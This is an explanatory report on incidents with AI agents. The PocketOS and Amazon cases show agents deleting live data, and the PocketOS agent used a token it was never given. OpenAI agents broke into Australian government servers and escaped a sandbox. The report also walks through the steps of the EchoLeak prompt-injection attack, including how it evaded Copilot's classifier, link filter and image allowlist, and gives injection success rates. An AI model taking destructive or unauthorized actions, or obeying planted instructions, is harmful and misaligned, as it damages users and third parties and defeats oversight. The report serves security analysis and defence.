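PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the deletion of the company's live database to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*), and its hosting company, Railway, published its own within days (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Crane and Railway agree on the main events but disagree about who was to blame.

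PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, which Crane described as Anthropic's flagship model. During a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, the agent found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database.

To do that, the agent searched for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single command to delete the volume, which turned out to hold PocketOS's live data. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

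PocketOS had never assigned this token to the agent. The scope of an agent's own credential is therefore a poor guide to what it can do if it can find others. In this case, the agent's access was limited only by the combined scope of every credential it could find and use. Hackers search stolen code for secrets in much the same way, but this agent was only trying to finish a repair. A scripted bot uses the credential specified in its script and doesn't search for others.

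When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and hadn't checked. Crane presents this as a confession, but it deserves the same caution as the Replit agent's account of panic. The evidence for the token and the delete command is stronger because Railway confirms both.

The agent also listed rules it had broken. The one it quoted at length prohibits destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, though a sensible employee would see that the rule's purpose applied to both. A written rule can list only the dangers its author thought of, and an agent with a command line can do damage in many other ways.

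Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing", and the case supports him. Restrictions built into the software can fail too. Crane cites another case, in which a Cursor agent deleted files after a user told it to stop. A Cursor employee admitted in December 2025 that there was "a critical bug" in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves.

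### How PocketOS got its data back

Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "got the same answer a CI job would have" (a CI job is an automated script that builds and tests software). The API was designed on the assumption that whoever sent a delete command had already decided to delete something.

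Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Crane restored a three-month-old copy, then spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as customers arrived to pick up cars.

Railway had separate disaster backups at another location, and on Sunday Crane reported that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes once he had connected with Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). The 30 minutes exclude Crane's earlier wait. He had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still hadn't told him whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, so Crane, like Lemkin, had good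 reason to think that recoverable data was gone.

Railway now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours, and delays deleting the backups as well. If it had done so earlier, the agent's bad guess would still have caused an interruption, but probably nobody would have had to spend a weekend reconstructing bookings.

The two companies also dispute whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be limited. Abdelwahab says Railway offered tokens restricted to a single workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest access available. He admits the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

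Railway seems to be right that narrower tokens existed, but their restrictions limit where a token works, and Crane needed to limit what the token could do. A token restricted to staging would have protected the live data, but it probably couldn't have managed the live service's domains, which was the job Crane created it for. Nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that a project token could change domains in the live environment without also being able to delete storage. Railway's OAuth option has finer permissions, but Railway designed it for outside applications.

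Railway recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which uses a common standard for linking AI models to tools. The server issues short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach, and offers a fixed set of tools. Because the set is fixed, Abdelwahab writes, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". This claim is too strong, because the PocketOS agent caused the damage with a token it found on disk, and an agent connected through the new server could do the same if an old token were still in a file.

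Many users on X also blamed PocketOS, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. They have a point, since the company left a powerful, long-lived token in a file and had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane had already answered part of this criticism, saying he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do.

### Amazon's argument that access was at fault

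The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. According to Reuters' summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon confirmed an interruption but disputed its importance and cause. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about it. The company blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. The Decoder reports that Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

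Amazon didn't say in its statement how long the interruption lasted or what Kiro did. The claim that Kiro deleted the environment therefore depends on the newspaper's unnamed sources, though Amazon could have denied it there but didn't.

Amazon has a strong case that the outage was an access problem. The engineer's role, the set of permissions he or she was working with, allowed more than it should have. Kiro couldn't have caused the outage without those extra permissions, and a tired engineer could have used them to cause it without Kiro. People have caused worse outages at AWS. King (2017) reported in *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* that a typo had disrupted numerous companies' online services that year.

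The argument is also practical, because a company can inspect and correct a role but can't inspect a model's next choice. If Amazon had blamed Kiro and gone back to doing the work by hand, the faulty role would still have been there for the next mistake. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It had an interest in this conclusion because it sells Kiro, but that doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

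Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week of March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. These incidents are sometimes described as another case of this kind. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved code written by AI. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

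Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* draws lessons for agents from these outages. But Amazon says an engineer, not an agent, took the harmful step by acting on the advice. The incident is better evidence that putting a person between the AI and the system doesn't help much when that person trusts bad advice.

### Would a fixed script have done the same?

Three things came together in each deletion: access beyond what the task needed, a missing safeguard, and a step the agent chose.

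| Case | Excess access | Missing safeguard | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Could change live data while building an app | No enforced freeze, and no separate live database | Ran destructive commands despite the warnings |
| PocketOS | A token for managing domains could delete storage | No confirmation or delay, and backups that vanished with the data | Looked for a token and deleted a volume |
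| Amazon | A misconfigured role | No mandatory peer review for production access | Deleted and recreated an environment, according to the Financial Times |

Amazon wrote that the same issue could occur with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". The comparison with manual action is a good one, because an employee, like an agent, chooses her steps as she goes and can choose badly.

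The comparison with other tools is weaker. A script with the same access could have deleted the same things, but, as GSA argued about its bots, only if someone had programmed it to. That argument fits PocketOS very well, because a script that only added and removed domains could have used Crane's token for years without touching a volume. In Lemkin's case, a script would have responded to an empty query result by destroying records only if a programmer had told it to.

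Amazon's case is closer to ordinary automation. Engineers write scripts that delete and rebuild an environment, and such a script could have caused the same outage if it ran with too much access or in the wrong place. But an engineer would have decided on the deletion beforehand, and a colleague could have seen it in the script. With Kiro, the engineers may have approved a change in general terms and left the method to the agent.

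Amazon is right to fix access first, because narrower access would have prevented all three deletions, whatever the agents chose to do. But it goes too far in calling the AI's involvement a coincidence. If the newspaper's account is correct, the deletion happened because Kiro chose to do it, though the faulty role made it possible.

Amazon's response included mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. This is harder to do well for an agent than for a script, because a colleague who approves an agent's access before it starts can't yet see what steps it will take. The review would be more useful after the agent proposes a deletion but before it carries it out, but Amazon doesn't specify when the review takes place.

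Crane similarly wanted hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Asking the caller to type "DELETE" would give much less protection, because an agent can type that too.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Long before AI agents, software was causing damage faster than people could react. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US brokerage, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how it happened.

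Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. The old function would no longer stop when an order was filled, but this did no harm while nobody used it.

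In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the yes-or-no setting, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check. When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg.

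That server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, nearly 19,000 per order, involving 397 million shares.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Like GSA's unread bot logs, the emails could serve as a warning only if someone was assigned to read them.

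After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This left the old code running on those servers, so Power Peg began processing orders there too.

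Abdelwahab argues that a person who realises she has made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. Knight's technicians also kept going and made things worse, so the contrast overstates how well people respond to mistakes, at least under pressure.

Like an orphaned credential, Power Peg still worked nine years after it was no longer needed. It also shows that a script limits what a program does only if the organisation knows which script is running, and Knight was wrong about one of its eight servers.

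The SEC traced the loss to a missed server, a reused flag and a function that Knight had moved seven years earlier. It concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Crane and Lemkin know which safeguards were missing, but they have only what their agents wrote afterwards to explain why the agents chose to delete anything. Knight's faulty code would have produced the same error if run again, but a coding agent might do something else if given the same task again.

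Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying most of the findings (SEC, 2013). The SEC also criticised Knight's narrow response to earlier accidents. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices in the real market, losing nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

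Railway's 48-hour delay wouldn't have helped Knight, because a broker can't simply undo millions of trades with other people. Knight needed a limit that stopped the orders automatically. One of its trading groups already had a system that automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but the router had nothing similar.

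## A hidden instruction in an email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

The coding agents at Replit and PocketOS did their damage while working on their own users' tasks. An outsider can also steer an AI system by planting text that it will later read, which is called prompt injection. A flaw called EchoLeak made this possible in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and disclosed it in June, after Microsoft had fixed it. By sending an employee one email, an outsider could have obtained confidential data that Copilot had gathered for her.

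### How the email worked

When an employee asks Copilot about a project, it searches her mailbox, files and Teams chats for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with her question. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can email an employee, and the search includes emails from outside the company.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how Aim Labs used this. In outline, the attack had four steps:

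1. The attacker sends an email that looks like routine office business. Its text includes a request to pick out sensitive information and add it to a web address that the attacker controls.
2. Some time later the employee asks Copilot a question, and the search returns the email among the relevant passages.
3. The model follows the request. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains the secret.
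4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, as browsers do automatically. That sends the address, with the secret in it, to the attacker's server.

The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, which is why researchers call this a "zero-click" attack.

Microsoft had defences against several of these steps, but Aim Labs got past them all. A classifier trained to recognise prompt injection checked incoming text. The researchers phrased their request as if it were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier missed it. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers but did not catch links written in an alternative format. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, mostly Microsoft's own. One of these belonged to a Teams service that would fetch content from any other address, so the researchers routed the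 secret through it.

The email also contained an instruction not to mention the email, and Copilot did not mention it in its answer. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study, notes that the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

The attack could expose any text in the model's context, including earlier messages in the conversation and any documents the search had found. The information exposed would therefore have depended largely on what the employee had been asking about.

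### Severity, fix and harm

The flaw is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. GCVE (2025), a database that republishes catalogue entries, lists two severity scores out of 10. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both scores are for an easy attack that requires no login and no action by the victim and exposes confidential data. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft also assumed that the damage could extend beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data.

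Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, the company began stripping embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside content. It also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations.

No customer appears to have lost data. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), marks the flaw as not exploited, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. CISA's entry in the catalogue also lists no exploitation. Victims would have had little reason to notice the attack, so these reports depend mainly on Microsoft's own records. Microsoft was well placed to check, because the zero-click version of the attack sent the stolen data through Microsoft Teams.

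Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. The product was real, but the only known attackers were researchers testing it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) saw less novelty in EchoLeak, describing it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia claims more narrowly that EchoLeak was the first to avoid the limits of earlier attacks, which either needed the user to point the assistant at the malicious text or could take only very limited data.

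### Why the access rules had nothing to refuse

The thieves who took Drift's tokens used them from their own servers, and Okta blocked them by restricting which IP addresses could use its tokens. With EchoLeak, the attacker never holds a credential. Copilot searches on behalf of an employee who has logged in properly and finds only documents she is entitled to read, so every access check correctly allows the search.

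Most remedies for stolen credentials therefore don't help. The employee has already completed two-factor authentication. Replacing her credentials wouldn't stop the attack, because the attacker doesn't have them. A token that expires in an hour still works when she asks her question.

Limiting what the employee can read would reduce the possible loss, but Copilot's access wasn't excessive in the way that PocketOS's token was, because it has to read her files to answer questions about them. Ravia argues that the attack violates least privilege in a different sense, because text from outside the company shouldn't be able to direct the use of data from inside it. Ordinary access rules cover which people and programs can open a file, but not which text can influence what happens to the contents afterwards.

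The approved list of image addresses came closest to the control needed, since it restricted where data could go. It failed because a server on the list would forward requests to unlisted servers.

The attack would also complicate an investigation. A record of file access would accurately show Copilot reading documents in response to the employee's question, but it would not show the email's influence. To find that, an investigator would need to know which passages the model received and what it wrote in reply.

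### Norm Hardy's confused deputy

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run. They could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use, and Tymshare had given it permission to write files in a system directory so it could save them. That directory also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for his debugging information. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

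Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to keep them apart. It needed Tymshare's authority to save statistics, but should have used only the customer's authority to save his debugging information.

The obvious fixes worked badly. The compiler could have refused to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare's engineers added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

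Hardy's preferred solution was a "capability", a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his own file rather than typing a name. He couldn't give it a capability for the billing file because he wouldn't have one. Hardy worked for a company that had built an operating system on this principle, so he was promoting a product, but his diagnosis of the compiler's problem is sound regardless of the product.

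Copilot was a confused deputy too. It used the employee's authority to open the documents, and an outsider's email determined where their contents went. At Tymshare, the customer's text could only supply a file name, so an engineer could, with some effort, find every place where the compiler wrote a file and decide whose authority should apply. But text in an email can change the task itself, and nobody can list all the ways a passage might affect a model's answer.

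In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. He argues that developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". He thinks developers can make attacks rarer and less damaging but can't rule them out.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

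His title refers to one of the best-known attacks on websites. Suppose a company's website lets suppliers look up an invoice by typing its number. The website inserts whatever they type into a command in SQL, a language for querying databases. If a supplier types SQL instead of a number, the database may run it, which could let the supplier read or delete everyone's invoices.

Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query. The website gives the database a command with a gap in it and passes the supplier's text separately as the value for the gap. The database never treats that value as part of the command. If the supplier types SQL, the database searches for an invoice with that text as its number and finds none.

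This didn't end the problem quickly. According to David C, attackers had known about SQL injection since the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010. Safer defaults made it rare on websites only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software.

A language model has no equivalent of the gap. The developer's instructions, the employee's question and the outsider's email reach it as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and it predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to disregard instructions between them. Reddy and Gujral recommend markers, and David C cites Microsoft research in which markers made injection harder. But markers are also just text in the sequence, so, like the code freeze that Jason Lemkin typed in capital letters, they make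 the right behaviour more likely but don't enforce it.

Language models also have to respond to the meaning of what they read, while a database doesn't need to understand an invoice number. When an employee asks Copilot what a client wants her to do, the answer depends on the requests in the client's email, so a model that ignored every request in outside text couldn't answer her. It has to report the client's requests without carrying them out, and the two can be hard to separate when an email asks for information.

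### How often attacks succeed on current models

Training has made models much more resistant since David C wrote. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks planted in material that an agent reads, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate thus fell about eighteenfold, to 0.21%. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, but EchoLeak was a planted attack, so the 0.21% is the relevant figure here.

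In this test, an automated attacker called GPT-Red wrote the malicious text. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's approach to train its models, so Astra's training had included similar attacks.

Gray Swan, a security company, ran a more independent test with 1,810 attacks selected from contests it had held earlier in 2026. The attacks were meant to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money while writing code, using software tools or operating a computer. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases against Astra with its safeguards on, and in 27.0% against Sol. The contests ended months before Astra's release, so the attackers probably hadn't tailored their text to it, and an attacker who did might succeed more often.

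In September, Anthropic also said Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an external test of planted instructions. Results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, varied widely with the setting. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but many did when the model operated a computer through its screen.

| Model | What the test measured | Attacks that succeeded |
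|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Automated attacks planted in what the agent reads, average rate | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, with safeguards | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
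| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, within 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |

A low failure rate is less reassuring when attackers can easily make many attempts. If each malicious email had an independent 0.21% chance of working, someone who sent 1,000 would have about an 88% chance of at least one success. This probably exaggerates the danger, because attempts aren't independent. If they were, a 17.8% chance per attempt would have made at least one success in 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 almost certain. The measured figure was 78.6%, so some scenarios evidently withstood every attempt.

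None of these percentages is the chance of a real breach, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes about the earlier OpenAI results. Real attackers also have to get their text in front of the model and, if they want data, find a way to get it out. But they can choose the setting in which a model is weakest, and a good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Sol resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's planted attacks, but in an OpenAI browsing task with a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information, it followed them 52% of the time. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message board test to provoke bad behaviour, and Astra never followed the instructions.

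### Limiting an agent after it reads untrusted text

Developers can also assume that some attacks will succeed and restrict what the agent can do afterwards. Willison calls the combination that makes data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one should block the theft.

Removing Copilot's access to private data would defeat its purpose. Excluding outside emails would have stopped EchoLeak, but Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that Copilot might then miss relevant information. For example, an employee who asked what a client had agreed to would get an answer based only on her colleagues' notes. Blocking the routes by which data can leave would limit Copilot least, because it can answer most questions without loading images from other websites. But developers have to find every route, and Microsoft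 had missed one in its own Teams service.

For agents that need to act on the outside world, such as by sending emails or entering bills, David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Ordinary software outside the model would enforce this, so the protection wouldn't depend on how well the model resists injection. For example, once a supplier's invoice is in the model's context, the software would refuse any request to delete a supplier or open another supplier's records.

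The rule can make an agent much less useful. A supplier can submit an invoice but can't enter a bill in the customer's accounting system, so an agent that had read the invoice couldn't enter it either. It also couldn't compare the price with the company's budget or other suppliers' quotes, which is part of what a manager would want when asking it to "flag anything odd". David C doesn't estimate how much usefulness would be lost, but the amount must vary a good deal by task, and a tool that only summarises public web pages would lose almost none.

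The company could recover some of the lost usefulness by splitting the work. A model with no access to any other system would read the invoice and fill in the supplier number, invoice number, date and amount. A conventional program would check each entry's format and then create the bill. A planted sentence can't pass as a date or an amount, so it would never reach anything with access to the accounts. But a legitimate note, such as a request not to pay last month's invoice as well, would also be lost unless a person read it.

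Planted text could still lead the model to enter $40,000 instead of $4,000, and the program would accept that as a valid amount. But the supplier could get the same result by printing $40,000 on the invoice, and the company already needs a way to catch inflated invoices.

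## An OpenAI agent in Australian government systems

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government server without an issued account or token, unlike Microsoft's Copilot and the coding agents at Replit, PocketOS and Amazon, which all worked with one. It was looking for figures on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website about Australia's national health insurance, run by the agency Services Australia. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

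### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI trains and tests its models on research questions that users might ask, which the models are supposed to answer from published information. One question concerned government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), a statement of 28 September, acknowledges that its models accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways during this work. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces most of the statement. The model was experimental, intended for internal use, and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

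The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare portal at around four or five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States). These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based largely on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent tried different techniques to get the information (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

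In an email to Services Australia on 10 September, OpenAI explained in general terms how the agent got in. The agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, "without a private account or password". It then read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file that it could read back.

The email also said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. But in a statement 18 days later, OpenAI said the agent had retrieved credentials, along with internal files and aggregate statistics. The correction matters because a stolen credential can keep working after someone fixes the flaw that exposed it. It isn't clear what these credentials gave access to, and OpenAI didn't report that the agent had used them.

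### Was it a break-in?

The day after Albanese announced the incident, Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found evidence that the agent might simply have followed the website's directions. He examined archived copies of the site, which had required no login for more than a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also allowed guest access, and the site's code sent visitors to the guest entrance. Martin suggested that the files the agent wrote might have been chart images, which the portal had long created when visitors requested charts. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (and not the article's author), told him it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

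The evidence published since then points to a real break-in. Guest access would explain why the agent needed no password, but not how it ran commands on the server or read source code. The test file that the agent created and read back also seems unlikely to have been a chart image. On 15 September, after several days of checks, Services Australia's security team confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

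Both accounts could be partly right. The agent may have got in through public access and then used a flaw to do things no guest should be able to do. Outsiders couldn't check what it did because neither OpenAI nor the government had released its activity logs by early October, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a chronology by Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents.

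### The other systems and the harm

OpenAI's September statement covered three other Australian systems. On 2 October the company told ABC News about a fifth system (*OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026).

| System | What the agents did, according to OpenAI | When OpenAI gave notice |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal | Ran commands on the server, took credentials, internal files and summary figures, and saved files there | 10 September |
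| Victorian health department's reporting system | Found an exposed access key and retrieved settings and aggregate survey statistics | 10 September |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Used a public map tool, which returned settings, logs and website details | 18 September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Retrieved statistics that were apparently public, and failed to get past access controls | 24 September |
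| New South Wales fire history service | Gathered summary fire statistics that weren't publicly available | 1 October |

These cases vary in seriousness. OpenAI thought the Institute's case fell below its threshold for notifying anyone, because the access looked like ordinary public use. In the Victorian case, the agent used a key it found, as the PocketOS agent had done, though OpenAI says it's unclear how much of the information the department meant to make accessible.

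Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that agents it linked to OpenAI had also probed the Institute and two American websites in May and June. According to Martin, the agents used real attack techniques while trying to collect ordinary data. OpenAI replied that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. One oddly configured website therefore can't fully explain the Medicare case, even if the portal's guest access made it easier.

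OpenAI says its agents accessed no individual medical or crime records. Albanese said there was a "clear indication" that the agent had obtained nobody's personal details from Services Australia, and called the direct implications minor. These statements are reassuring, but they are not independent confirmation. Some of the harm didn't involve personal records. An outsider had run commands on a government server, and the portal was offline when Martin wrote about it.

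### Who knew, and when

OpenAI didn't notice the intrusion at the time. It began reviewing its agents' past activity only after they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI's security staff had documented the Medicare access by 12 August.

They then waited at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, in an inbox where the public can report security problems to Services Australia. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the email on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend, they started checking whether the flaw was real, and they confirmed it on 15 September. That day Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency.

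The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator didn't hear about the incident until nine days after OpenAI's email. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian, Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Albanese announced the incident on 24 September, Australian time. The tabled messages show that government staff had worried OpenAI would announce it first.

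Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Albanese complained OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called its method of notification unacceptable. OpenAI said it had wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). But the email it eventually sent was five paragraphs long and wrong about the credentials, so the wait didn't produce a full account. As far as anyone has reported, the flaw also remained during those weeks, and other people could have found it.

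OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, told the same hearing that his company would have notified the government within days. Anthropic had not needed to do so in Australia because it had not found any unauthorised access to Australian government websites.

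The government was also slow, taking five days to pass a warning about a government server from a public inbox to the agency responsible for cyber security. But OpenAI accounted for most of the delay. The company took up to 54 days to discover the access and at least another 29 to report it.

### Why a list of credentials would not have shown the access

The earlier failures involved bots and tokens that an administrator could, in principle, have found on a list. Microsoft's test application had an entry in a directory, and Zscaler knew that its old Drift token still worked. OpenAI's agent would not have appeared even on a perfect inventory of every account, key and token that Services Australia had ever issued, each with a named owner and a recent review. The agency had no permission to narrow beforehand, no token to cancel afterwards, and no sponsor to call.

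At PocketOS, the agent's reach depended on the credentials it could find. In Australia, the agent could also use flaws it found in other people's software, so the reach of such an agent depends partly on how well outsiders maintain their websites. OpenAI could have listed "internet access" among the agent's permissions, but nobody reading that entry would have learned that the agent could run commands on a Medicare server.

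For Services Australia, the agent was much like any other intruder, and the usual defences apply. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had given advice on this on 11 August, a month before OpenAI's email, after an AI assistant exploited an Australian gym's booking system. The assistant reserved classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Directorate warned that agents might find and exploit vulnerabilities "at speed and scale", and told organisations that build online services to scan their software for flaws and check who is using it. After the Medicare incident, the Home Affairs department told agencies to take stock of their legacy systems, which is also an inventory, but of old software rather than credentials.

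Rules about service accounts would have had some value even in this case. A web server's program normally runs under its own account, so when an outsider makes the server carry out instructions, it uses that account's permissions, much as the compiler in Norm Hardy's story overwrote the billing file with Tymshare's authority. Least privilege limits which files and systems the instructions can reach, though it can't keep the outsider out. An inventory would also have helped with the clean-up, because the agency had to know what the retrieved credentials gave access to before it could safely replace them.

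### Network limits and monitoring at OpenAI

Services Australia had no relationship with the agent, so only OpenAI could have controlled it directly. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and gives its models stored copies of web pages instead. This is probably the strongest of its changes, because a request for a stored page never reaches the government's server. An agent therefore can't use the request to send that server instructions, whatever flaws the server has.

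Training on stored pages also gives a model less practice with the live websites its users may want it to search. The Medicare portal produces reports on request, but a stored copy contains only the reports someone has already saved.

The restriction also has to hold when a model tries to get around it. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, explains that the agent in the Hugging Face case broke out of a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and got onto the internet. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) traced the escape to a vulnerability in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally. A partial block could fail more simply. OpenAI's agents used outside browsing and download services to collect statistics from the Institute of Health and Welfare, so they could still have reached it if OpenAI had blocked the Institute's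 address but allowed those services. The EchoLeak attack got past Microsoft's list of approved addresses in a similar way.

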